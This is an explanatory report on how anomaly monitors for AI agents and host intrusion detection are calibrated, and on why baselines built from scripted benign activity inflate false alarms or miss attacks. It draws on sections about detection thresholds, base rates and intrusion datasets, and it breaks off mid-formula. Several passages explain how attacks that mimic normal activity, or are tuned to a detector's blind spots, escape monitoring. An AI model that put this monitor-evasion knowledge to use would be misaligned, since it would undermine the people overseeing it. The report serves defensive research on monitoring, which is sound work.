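# Whether anomaly monitors calibrated on scripted activity fail on deployed AI agents

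## How an anomaly monitor learns what is normal

An anomaly monitor is a program that watches activity in a computer system and raises an alarm when something differs from what it has learned to treat as normal. It learns from a benign baseline, a sample of harmless activity that its developers collect beforehand. Security researchers began using this technique against break-ins in the 1980s, and developers now propose it for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A good baseline is hard to collect. Host intrusion detectors, the monitors that protect single computers, have often learned from scripted activity, which is benign activity produced by a program, a fixed task list or a simulated user rather than by people doing their own work. A baseline mismatch occurs when benign activity in use differs from the baseline. The monitor then compares all activity with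 the wrong standard.

### What a host intrusion detector records

A running program, or process, can do little to a computer by itself. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network connection it has to ask the operating system, and each such request is a system call. A host intrusion detector looks for attacks in the record of these calls and of the processes, files and connections they involve. (Network detectors watch the traffic between machines instead.)

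Misuse detection compares such a record with the patterns of known attacks, so it cannot detect an attack that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly detection needs no description of the attack. It relies on the hypothesis, central to Denning's (1987) early intrusion-detection model, that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use in a system's audit records. This hypothesis can fail because some attacks look ordinary and many harmless events are rare. For instance, a program that runs out of disk space may follow a path through its code that it has never taken before.

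### Forrest's method on a small trace

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, gave the hypothesis a very simple form. They traced one program at a time during normal runs, discarded everything about its system calls except their order, and noted which call follows which at short range. Suppose a small program copies some text from one file to another and then checks its settings. A normal run might consist of seven calls:

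open, read, write, close, open, read, close

With a look-ahead of two, the method records for each call what came one place later and what came two places later.

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| open | read | write, close |
| read | write, close | close |
| write | close | open |
| close | open | read |

That table is the entire learned baseline. If an attacker makes the program launch another program where it would normally write, the third call becomes "exec". A trace of length L with look-ahead k contains k(L − (k+1)/2) pairs, which is eleven here. Four of them are missing from the table. Read–exec and exec–close are one call apart, and open–exec and exec–open are two calls apart. The mismatch score is the share of pairs that are missing, 4/11 or 36%.

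A harmless run can also score above zero. If the text file is long, the program may have to read twice before it writes (open, read, read, write, close, open, read, close). Three of the thirteen pairs in that trace are new because the baseline never included a long file, so the run scores 23%. But an attack that gets the program to copy a password file with the original seven calls scores zero, because the method ignores which file a call names.

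Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced the pairs with exact sequences. At length three, the normal run above contains five distinct sequences, and the run with "exec" contains three that are not among them. They then counted the positions where each new sequence differed from the closest stored one, and treated the new sequence as anomalous only if that count reached a chosen threshold.

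To record the normal behavior of sendmail, a Unix mail program, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 artificial messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of, including different lengths, encrypted contents, and forwarded and bounced mail. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, which reduced to about 1,500 table entries. Successful attacks on sendmail then gave mismatch scores between 0.3% and 4.2% with a window of six calls.

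This baseline was already scripted activity, by choice. Forrest and colleagues had considered recording real users' mail, but worried that any gap in the recording would make the method look better than it was, since unfamiliar but legitimate calls would count as anomalies. With a scripted baseline, however, they could not learn how often the detector would raise a false alarm in ordinary use. Hofmeyr and colleagues later pointed out that a synthetic baseline contains every normal variation by definition. To measure a false alarm rate, they traced lpr, a printing program, on 77 computers at MIT for two weeks. With 700 of the 2,766 print jobs as the baseline, they found about one false alarm per hundred jobs, or two a day, and doubling the baseline halved the rate. Some of the alarms came from people printing through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), which few people would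 think to script. This is a small result, from one program with one known attack for setting the threshold.

### From sequences to provenance graphs

Forrest's table describes a single program, but a serious intrusion tends to pass through several. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who exploits a flaw in a web browser, writes a file to disk, runs it with administrator rights, has it fetch further files from a remote server, and days later takes over the mail program. To follow such a chain, newer detectors build a provenance graph, whose nodes are the processes, files and network connections on a machine and whose edges are events in which one acted on another. Kairos, the detector presented in the paper, records when a process starts, closes or clones another process; opens, reads, writes or executes a file; or sends to or receives from a network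 connection.

*PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) rebuilt eight of these detectors in a common framework and found that most learn in the same way. The software turns file paths, command lines and addresses into numbers, cuts the graph into stretches of time, and trains a neural network on benign activity alone. The network's encoder condenses a node or edge and its surroundings into a list of numbers. Its decoder uses that list to reconstruct the original or to predict something about it, often the type of event an edge stands for. Training reduces the errors on benign data, so a large error in use means that training did not prepare the network for that input. The size of the error becomes the anomaly score, which measures how far an event or session departs from the benign baseline. For example, if the mail process has only ever read a certain kind of file, the network will predict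 "read", and "execute" will score high.

Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) set it at the highest score of any item in a held-out sample of benign activity. The monitor therefore depends on baseline activity both to train its network and to set its threshold.

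Despite their added complexity, these detectors may not differ much from a list of things seen before. Guerra and colleagues also tested a plain allowlist, which flags any program name or path that did not occur in training. On four standard datasets, it matched or beat their selected learned detectors on key measures at a fixed threshold. On the one dataset with much more detailed logs, a more elaborate network ranked attacks better than the other learned systems. Both approaches still depend on the baseline. Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that Kairos observes the system thoroughly during its learning period, and they exclude later changes in benign behaviour from the threats it is meant to handle. They describe that exclusion as standard for anomaly detectors, though they tested ways to soften it.

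### Agents and their session logs

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The working one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or calling outside services, and the software developer Simon Willison puts it more briefly: a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, write the loop down formally. At step t the agent has a history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁) of actions and the observations that came back, and it chooses its next action as

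aₜ = π(h, G, T)

where G is the goal, T the set of available tools, and π the agent's policy, which is to say the language model and the software around it. Most actions are tool calls. Harm can enter through the goal, when a user asks for something the agent should not do, or through an observation, when a web page or file contains hidden instructions.

An agent session is one run of this loop, with the user's requests, the agent's messages and its tool calls. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each log holds the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Sessions with a log averaged about 46 tool calls. A monitor may receive less than this. For example, one placed at the gateway between agent and tools receives the calls but not the reasoning.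 Anthropic had no reliable way to group separate requests to its public programming interface into sessions, so its researchers studied those tool calls one at a time.

Forrest's method applies to agents almost unchanged. A monitor records the tool calls of harmless sessions, learns that a coding agent tends to search, view a file, edit it, run the tests and commit the change, and flags a session that takes an unfamiliar path. Liu and colleagues do roughly this, and also check whether the contents of the calls fit together. The added check matters because a tool's name may not show what a call does. The operating system that Hofmeyr and colleagues studied had 182 system calls, each with a narrow meaning. An agent's shell tool accepts any command, and shell interaction made up 37% of the tool calls that Richards and colleagues counted. Three shell calls in a row have the same names whether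 the agent is running tests or deleting a database. A useful monitor therefore has to read the arguments, which vary enormously even in harmless sessions.

### Three kinds of monitor

Not every monitor for agents learns a baseline, and a mismatch cannot affect them all in the same way.

A baseline monitor, such as the one just described, learns from harmless sessions and flags departures from them. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of both attacks and harmless sessions belong here too, since they also learn what is normal from the harmless examples.

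A rule-based monitor applies conditions that somebody wrote in advance, such as no payments above a certain sum or no customer data sent to outside addresses. It doesn't learn from a sample of benign activity, so an unrepresentative sample can't mislead it. But Liu and colleagues argue that comprehensive rules take a great deal of manual work and still leave gaps that attacks get through.

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to assess whether a session log looks harmful, without first learning a benign baseline. Its standard for ordinary behavior comes from its general training and the wording of the prompt. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) includes both these judges and monitors that compare new sessions with learned templates in its survey of earlier work.

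A monitor that uses a language model can still be a baseline monitor. Liu and colleagues' monitor, for example, uses language models to summarise normal behaviour into constraints. A judge that returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100 also has a benign baseline if its operators choose its threshold by looking at scores on harmless sessions.

### Measuring the errors

Four measures recur in the evidence. The true positive rate is the share of malicious items that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. These three depend on the alarm threshold, but the fourth, AUC ("area under the curve"), does not. AUC is the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

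They can disagree wildly about the same detector. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, ran several provenance-graph detectors on a Windows test machine with 44 malicious nodes and 23,573 benign ones. Three of them, with precision worked out from the average counts over ten runs, did as follows. (Kairos appears in an adapted form that flags single nodes.)

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | AUC |
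| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthrus | 2.3% | 0.01% | 26% | 0.97 |
| Kairos | 95% | 12% | 1.5% | 0.94 |
| Flash | 26% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.90 |

Orthrus ranks the nodes best but catches only one of the 44 malicious nodes, because its threshold is far too high for this machine. Kairos catches 42 but also raises 2,821 false alarms. Flash has a false positive rate below 5%, but 99 of every 100 alarms it raises are false.

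Precision is poor because attacks are rare, and real logs can be more lopsided than this one. In the browser attack that Cheng and colleagues describe, about 3,100 of 32.4 million log entries belonged to the attacker. A detector that judged each entry separately, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would raise about 32,000 false alarms, more than ten for every malicious entry. A rate per tool call is also a different quantity from a rate per session, and studies define "session" differently. For Richards and colleagues, it is a single execution of the agent, while in *SWE-chat* (2026), another collection of coding-agent logs, it means a whole multi-turn conversation between user and agent.

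### Two senses of "miss"

A monitor calibrated on scripted activity could fail on real agents in two ways. Its baseline may lack benign behaviour that real agents show, such as retrying a failing command forty times or installing an obscure package. This gap in the data appears first as false alarms, and harmless sessions from deployed agents are enough to measure it. The monitor may also overlook harmful behaviour, and measuring these missed attacks requires sessions in which something harmful happened.

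False alarms and missed attacks need separate evidence. In the small trace above, the long text file caused a false alarm because it was absent from the baseline. The monitor missed the theft of the password file even though the baseline described the program's normal run perfectly, and no amount of extra benign data would have helped the monitor detect it.

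## How a mismatched baseline causes false alarms and missed attacks

Developers usually choose an alarm threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. They score a sample of benign activity and place the threshold so that only a small share of it, α, scores higher. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

where τ is the threshold, C is the benign sample, s(x) is the anomaly score of item x, and Q₁₋α picks out the score that a share 1 − α of the sample does not exceed.

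If C consists of scripted activity, α is the false positive rate on scripts. The false positive rate in deployment depends on the scores of real benign activity, which the developers haven't seen. The rule doesn't use attack scores either.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a monitor gives each agent session one score, and the scores follow normal distributions (bell curves).

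| Sessions | Mean score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted benign | 0 | 1 |
| Real benign | 1 | 1.5 |
| Attacks | 4 | 1 |

The developers want a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a normal distribution, 0.1% of values lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so the developers set the threshold at 3.09. That threshold is only (3.09 − 1)/1.5 = 1.39 standard deviations above the mean for real benign sessions, so about 8.2% of them exceed it. At 10,000 benign sessions a day, the developers expect 10 false alarms and get about 820. The monitor does catch about 82% of attacks.

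Restoring a 0.1% false-alarm rate on real sessions requires raising the threshold to 1 + 1.5 × 3.09, or about 5.6, which is well above the average attack score.

| Threshold | False positive rate, scripted | False positive rate, real | False alarms per 10,000 real sessions | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 8.2% | 820 | 82% |
| 4.00 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 230 | 50% |
| 5.64 | under 0.0001% | 0.1% | 10 | 5% |

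No threshold gives both the 0.1% false alarm rate and the 82% detection rate the developers thought they had. When somebody raises the threshold to get rid of the false alarms caused by the mismatch, the monitor misses more attacks.

Either the higher mean or the wider spread alone would raise the false positive rate to about 2%, but together they raise it to 8.2%. That is 82 times the 0.1% the developers allowed on scripts. If they had allowed 5%, the rate on real sessions would have been 33%, about seven times as high. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds because the two distributions differ most, in relative terms, in the far tail.

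*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a case of a mismatched baseline causing false alarms in a detector of maliciously altered images. Heavy but harmless random noise raised a 5% false positive rate to 17.5% and a 1% rate to 12.4%. Milder noise barely changed either rate, so some mismatches are too small to matter.

### The same trade on real prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model produce content it would normally refuse. They set thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless real prompts, depending on which of four chat models it was protecting. Calibrating on an equally small sample of real prompts gave a lower rate, so the small sample size did not cause the extra false alarms.

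Setting the threshold on real prompts instead cut the false positive rate for one model, Llama-2, from 23.6% to 5.4%, but average detection across twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. These figures come from single prompts to chat models, so they can't be carried over to agent sessions, though the pattern is the same as in the worked example.

A mismatched baseline can also set the threshold too high for real users, so the detector misses attacks. With the chat model Mistral, another detector flagged only 2.6% of real prompts, when its threshold should have allowed 5%, and caught 3.7% of attacks. With a threshold set on real prompts, it caught 9.4%, although part of that gain came from a false positive rate of 7.2%, above the 5% target.

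Scripts could produce this kind of error if they exercise strange features more often than people do, as Forrest and colleagues' artificial messages may have. In the invented example, suppose real benign scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.5. A threshold of about 1.55 would then hold false alarms to 0.1% and catch 99% of attacks, but the threshold set from the scripted baseline would be 3.09 and would miss 18% of them. Operators would have little reason to suspect a problem, because the only symptom would be a low number of alarms.

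### Acts that users and attackers share

Changing the threshold alone does not change the attack scores, but if the developers also retrain the monitor on real activity, those scores can fall.

In the small trace above, the attack stood out under Forrest's method because launching another program in place of the write produced four unfamiliar pairs. If some real users have the program launch a compression tool at that point, a baseline recorded from them contains all four pairs, and the attack scores zero. Adding harmless runs to the table can never raise an attack's score and will sometimes lower it.

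A neural network can lose sensitivity in a similar way. Suppose that retraining brings the real benign scores in the invented example down to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 3.09 gives 0.1% false alarms. If the attacks still average 4, the monitor catches 82% of them. If they resemble what real users do and their average drops to 2, it catches 14%. A better baseline can therefore help or hurt detection, depending on the attack. Copying a whole folder to an outside server may be theft or a backup, and if the scripts never make backups, the theft will look more distinctive than it is.

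In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) question whether attacks on networks are unusual at all. They cite one day's logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in which 138 outside machines made about 8 million connection attempts while scanning for targets, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. A monitor trained on this traffic without any filtering would treat scanning as normal. Their argument is weaker for a single computer, which may not face a comparable constant background of scans. But they also cite work by Tan and colleagues on host detectors, in which the attacker finds out what kinds of activity a detector misses and alters the attack to match.

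Classifiers trained on labelled attacks can fail in a different way, by learning where their examples came from. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector of malicious Android apps trained on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when both kinds came from Google's store. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the source of the apps. A classifier trained on scripted benign sessions and hand-made attacks could likewise learn to recognise the script, and nobody would notice until it encountered an attack that resembled the scripted sessions.

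### When the ranking survives

AUC can stay high while the threshold fails, most simply when a change affects every score alike. If a new version of the logging software added 1 to all scores in the invented example, benign and malicious, the old threshold would produce 1.8% false alarms instead of 0.1%. AUC would remain 0.998 because the order of the scores would not change, and raising the threshold by 1 would restore the original error rates. Any other change that preserves the order of the scores would also leave AUC the same and could be fixed by adjusting the threshold.

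The shift from scripted to real sessions in the example is worse, because the benign scores move towards the attack scores and spread out. This makes the threshold unsuitable and also worsens the ranking, with AUC falling from 0.998 to 0.952. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches only 5% of attacks. Its AUC still looks good because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which no operator would use.

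Real detectors show the same gap between AUC and detection rate. On the Thunderbird system logs, the detector in *RankShift* (2026) had an AUC of 0.983 but caught only 21% of anomalies with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. For one family of jailbreaks, Tehabsim and colleagues found an AUC of 0.942 but a detection rate of only 11.4% at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At a false positive rate of 7.6%, the detector caught every attack in that family, so nearly all of them had scored just under the earlier threshold.

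If the ranking has worsened, new benign data may or may not restore it. *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases for detectors that compare an item's features (the numbers describing it) with a stored reference of normal items. It proves that if a shift applies the same reversible change to every item's features, the best achievable ranking is as good as before. A detector with an out-of-date reference may rank badly, but the features still contain the information it needs. If the shift instead varies from item to item along the direction that separates normal from abnormal, it destroys information that no new reference can restore.

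They then tested detectors of faulty industrial products under changed lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Average AUC fell by 20 to 45 points, depending on the image model. Replacing only the reference, with 16 normal images from the new conditions, recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the loss. This is strong evidence that an outdated baseline can cause most of a ranking failure. However, a lighting change affects every photograph in much the same way, whereas real users differ from each other as well as from a script. New data therefore probably can't undo all the damage from a scripted baseline.

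### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Rare attacks make for poor precision even at a low false positive rate, as the browser attack showed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out with Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of items that are malicious, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes π = 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. A perfect detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 then has a precision of 0.00002/(0.00002 + 0.00001), which is about 66%. With a more realistic true positive rate of 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%,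 even when the detector catches everything.

The false positive rate (FPR) matters so much because it applies to benign activity, which is the vast majority of all activity. As a rule of thumb, half of all alarms are false once FPR reaches π × TPR, where π is the share of activity that is malicious. Axelsson thought operators would stop trusting a system at about that point. That estimate relied on studies of industrial control rooms because no one had run the experiment for intrusion detection. If Axelsson was right, false alarms cause missed attacks even when nobody changes the threshold, because people stop reading the alarms.

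A mismatched baseline makes this worse. Suppose that 10 attacks a day accompany the 10,000 harmless sessions in the invented example. If real sessions matched the scripted baseline, the monitor would produce about 8 correct alarms and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 45%. On the actual sessions, it produces the same 8 correct alarms but more than 800 false ones, so precision falls to 1%. Raising the threshold to 5.6 brings precision back only to 5%, because the monitor then catches just one attack every two days.

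Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 depends on the unit being scored, and a monitor that scores whole sessions judges far fewer items than one that scores audit records. Still, progress towards such rates has been slow. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most detectors that do not rely on known attack patterns still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which concerns attackers who use tools already installed on a computer, describes models that raised far more false alarms than the researchers expected, an excess they eventually traced to the base rate.

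### What a clean test run proves

A monitor that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise them in deployment. If it raises none in n independent benign trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate at about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) explained this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons reporting operations with no complications. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above 30.

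A thousand sessions without a false alarm are thus compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or 30 false alarms a day at 10,000 sessions. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes 3,000 such sessions, and supporting Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000.

Uncertainty about the false positive rate also makes precision uncertain. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a newborn who tested positive for a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000. The test had given no positive result in 13,000 earlier babies. The baby certainly had the disorder if the test's false positive rate was zero, but the probability was only 1.7% if the rate was at the rule's upper limit, 3 in 13,000. Smith and colleagues combined the test's record with a prior guess of 1 false positive in 1,000 and arrived at 5.3%, and the baby turned out to be healthy.

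Sample size also affects the false positive rate when developers set the threshold at the highest score in a held-out benign sample, as Guerra and colleagues did. If the next benign item comes from the same population as the N items in the sample, each of the N + 1 items is equally likely to score highest. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) points out that the false positive rate is therefore 1/(N + 1) on average, even if developers didn't intend it. When Moon and colleagues used only part of one provenance-graph detector's held-out day, without changing the detector, its median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

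All of these calculations assume that trials are drawn independently from the population the monitor will be used on. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) argues that several factory images of one specimen should not count as several trials. Similarly, a script that runs the same twenty tasks a hundred times each may supply closer to twenty independent trials than two thousand. If none of twenty independent trials produces a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is still 14%.

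Testing on more of the same scripts does not reveal a mismatch either. In an early US military evaluation that used simulated traffic, detectors did much worse on new attacks but raised no more false alarms than before. Axelsson conjectured that the organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background. Mahoney and Chan (2003) later found signs that the simulated traffic in a 1999 successor could make false alarm rates artificially low.

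In the invented example, a cautious developer might set the threshold at 5 and see no alarms in 10,000 scripted sessions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% for the false positive rate on scripted sessions. On real sessions, the rate would be 0.38%, almost thirteen times that limit, and the monitor would catch 16% of attacks.

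## What scripted benign activity is and how it can be measured

Developers can judge a benign baseline before deployment by asking who or what produced it and measuring how regular and varied it is.

### Four degrees of scripting

Suppose a dataset needs examples of someone reading email. A fixed script opens the same mailbox at nine o'clock every day and sends the same reply. A randomised user simulator draws the time, the message and the reply from lists or probability distributions, so its activity varies from day to day, but it never does anything its developer didn't include. A person following instructions in a test makes typing errors and takes wrong turns, but somebody else has chosen the tasks. Only people doing their own work produce unscripted activity. They choose their own tasks, and may forget a password, open an attachment in the wrong program or spend the morning on something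 no test designer would think to include.

Hofmeyr and colleagues used both extremes in 1998, with artificial inputs for some traces and live users for others. Most public datasets since then have stayed near the scripted end for practical reasons. Researchers can attack a simulated network without disrupting anyone's work and publish the recording without exposing anyone's email. Developers can also rerun the same script after modifying a detector.

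*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) describes how an IBM group in Zurich considered three ways to produce benign activity in 1998. The group could model users, run the test suites that operating-system developers write, or replay recordings of live activity. It leaned towards test suites, but recognised that they might bias the results on false alarms.

### DARPA's simulated air base

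In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large comparisons of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the source of the data, an isolated network representing a fictional Air Force base and the internet outside. Programs simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries, managers and other users, who sent mail, browsed the web, transferred files and logged in to remote computers. Human actors added activity too complex to automate. The engineers matched the volume of traffic, its variation over the day and the mix of services to measurements from a small Air Force base. The recordings included host audit logs as well as network traffic. More than 90 sites downloaded at least part of the 1998 set.

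McHugh's main objection concerned false alarms. These come from the background activity, so the evaluators needed to show that detectors behave similarly on artificial and real backgrounds, but McHugh found no such test in the published record. The laboratory claimed that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic. As far as McHugh could tell, it based that claim on the wording of emails and on how often people used various Unix utilities, and ignored what they did inside those utilities.

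McHugh also noted that the simulated traffic lacked the "crud" of real networks, the odd but harmless traffic that badly written software produces. Some crud, such as a spontaneous storm of packets, looks just like an attack. The simulated traffic was also light, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four training days that McHugh checked, compared with about 500 for a university building with some 100 workstations.

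Lippmann and colleagues reply that low rates were typical of the traffic they measured when the project began. They also report that a detector in use at the Air Force had a false alarm rate similar to that of a keyword-matching reference system in the 1998 evaluation. This gives some reassurance about keyword matching but little about anomaly detectors, because a keyword matcher does not learn a baseline. McHugh left open whether the artificial background had distorted the results, and argued that the evaluators had the burden of proof.

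Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, compared the two attack-free weeks of the 1999 network data with traffic to the main server of a university computer science department, most of it from late 2002. They counted how many different values occurred for each feature of the incoming traffic.

| Feature of incoming traffic | Values in simulated traffic | Values in real traffic |
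| --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses of remote clients | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel | 9 | 177 |
| Window size, the amount of data a computer says it can accept | 7 | 523 |
| First four option bytes of a connection's opening packet | 1 | 103 |
| Keywords in web requests | 6 | 72 |
| Browsers and other programs named in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Names that mail senders gave in a "HELO" greeting | 3 | 1,839 |

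Part of the gap arose because the real traffic was newer and contained about four times as many opening packets and five times as many web requests. But it also had hundreds of times as many sender names as the simulation, even though it contained fewer mail requests. Some of the variety came from mistakes, such as "Connection" spelled with three n's in a row.

How variety grew over time matters more for a monitor. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the simulated traffic, while 53% of the addresses in the real traffic appeared only in the second half of the recording. A developer watching the simulated traffic would soon conclude that the baseline was complete. On the real server, new values kept arriving, and each could set off a false alarm.

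The regularity also made attacks easier to catch. Mahoney and Chan demonstrated this with a detector that should have been too simple to work. It examines one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection and raises an alarm if that byte has a value that did not appear in training. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which would have placed it among the leading systems in the 1999 evaluation. Many of those attacks were on public web and mail servers, which should routinely receive connections from unfamiliar addresses.

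They then mixed the real traffic into both the training and the test data. The detector now caught no attacks and raised no false alarms, because every value in the test data had already occurred in training. A version that examined the time-to-live byte had caught 24 attacks with 4 false alarms before the mixing, but caught only 5 attacks with 43 false alarms afterward. In earlier work, Mahoney and Chan had noticed that many attack packets had a time-to-live exactly one lower than the background traffic. They believed this was because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the background on different physical machines.

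This is strong evidence that a scripted background can make a test understate false alarms and overstate detection at the same time. But it comes from network traffic, with only one real server for comparison. McHugh also did not examine the host audit logs in detail, so the case against scripted baselines for host detectors depends on later datasets.

### Host datasets since 2018

DARPA's Transparent Computing programme produced the recordings that most provenance-graph detectors have used. In its 2018 exercise, attackers spent two weeks breaking into machines that ran five systems for recording provenance. Han, Mickens and colleagues (2020) say in *Xanthus* that DARPA scripted the harmless background activity, including simulated logins to remote-access servers. They asked DARPA for details but could not obtain the scripts.

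DARPA's larger *Operationally Transparent Cyber (OpTC)* dataset followed in 2019 and recorded between 500 and 1,000 virtual Windows machines. Its developers programmed the machines to create, edit and delete documents and presentations, exchange emails with attachments, and browse websites. On the first night of the evaluation, the team left the machines running unattended to collect more baseline data. Unattended machines are harmless, but their logs contain little that resembles ordinary work.

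Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021), in *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset*, counted more than 17 billion events in OpTC. Shell commands, which a user types to control the computer, were almost absent from the benign events but made up a noticeable share of the malicious ones. A detector could therefore do well on this dataset by treating any shell command as suspicious. In an office with system administrators or programmers, the same rule would produce frequent false alarms.

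OpTC's own documentation gives little detail about the benign activity. *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC*, a 2025 talk by Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud, shows a log entry in which a Python program deletes a scheduled task named "KickoffAutoLoginRandom". The name suggests some randomness, and the task was apparently part of the software that logged simulated users in. If so, a monitor trained on these logs learns the traces of the simulation software as normal activity. Majorczyk and colleagues urge dataset makers to describe how they generate normal activity and to evaluate the result.

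The DEDALE dataset covers 55 machines over 28 days in 2025, with two weeks of only benign behaviour before the attack begins. Its users are still synthetic, according to FKIE-CAD's catalogue entry.

The ATLAS dataset of 2021 contains ten attack scenarios on Windows machines, with benign activity generated by automated scripts. *ATLASv2* (Riddle, Westfall and Bates, 2023) repeated the ten attacks with people in place of the scripts. Two researchers used the victim machines as their main workstations for four days, about eight hours a day. They attended Zoom meetings, worked on Office documents, exchanged email attachments, chatted and watched videos. On the fifth day they kept working while the attacks took place. ATLASv2 also recorded more kinds of log and fitted the attacks into the users' work, so the two datasets differ in more than their benign activity.

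ATLASv2 is the most natural of the public datasets with a full set of documented attacks, but its sample is only two people. Both were security researchers who knew they were being recorded, and one ran a small web server to imitate a company's internal site. The machines used Windows 7, which was already old at the time. Each attack scenario began from a separate saved copy of the virtual machine, so each attack log opens with a similar burst of start-up activity. Riddle and colleagues advise anyone testing an anomaly detector to account for this, since a detector could flag the burst and appear to have noticed an attack.

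The most recent dataset here combines activity from human volunteers and a language-model agent. Cai, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* at a February 2026 workshop of NDSS, a security conference. The volunteers imitated typical users in a controlled environment by browsing TikTok, checking email, playing video games, editing documents, and installing and updating software. The agent, which can operate a computer, produced the rest of the benign activity by browsing the web and using office programs. It can vary its actions more freely than a list of websites allows, but it is still a simulated user. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their benign data may miss much normal behaviour, partly because they recorded it in separate sessions and cannot follow a process or file from one session to the next.

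Some datasets record people at work. Anjum and colleagues compare OpTC with two from Los Alamos National Laboratory, each covering about 17,500 computers. The 2015 release spans 58 days and labels 749 events as malicious, all of them logins. It omits most of the information on which process started which, which rules out building a good provenance graph. The 2018 release spans 90 days but has no documented attacks and no shell commands. Researchers can use such data to count false alarms but hardly to measure missed attacks. Xiao and colleagues addressed this problem by collecting logs from the customers of two commercial security services, with about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users, and investigating real attacks in them by hand.

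| Source of benign activity | Datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed script or user simulator | DARPA 1998 and 1999 (with some human actors), Transparent Computing, OpTC, ATLAS, DEDALE, the agent's part of the 2026 dataset |
| People following instructions | The volunteers' part of the 2026 dataset |
| People doing their own work | ATLASv2 (mostly), Los Alamos, the customer logs of Xiao and colleagues |

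The first row groups fixed scripts with randomised simulators because an outsider often cannot tell them apart without the code. This is one reason to measure the recordings themselves.

### Regularity

A simple script gives itself away by its timing. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, look for this with autocorrelation, which compares a series of counts with a delayed copy of itself. Let xₜ be the number of times a certain behaviour occurs in interval t, x̄ the average over all n intervals, and k the delay. The usual formula is

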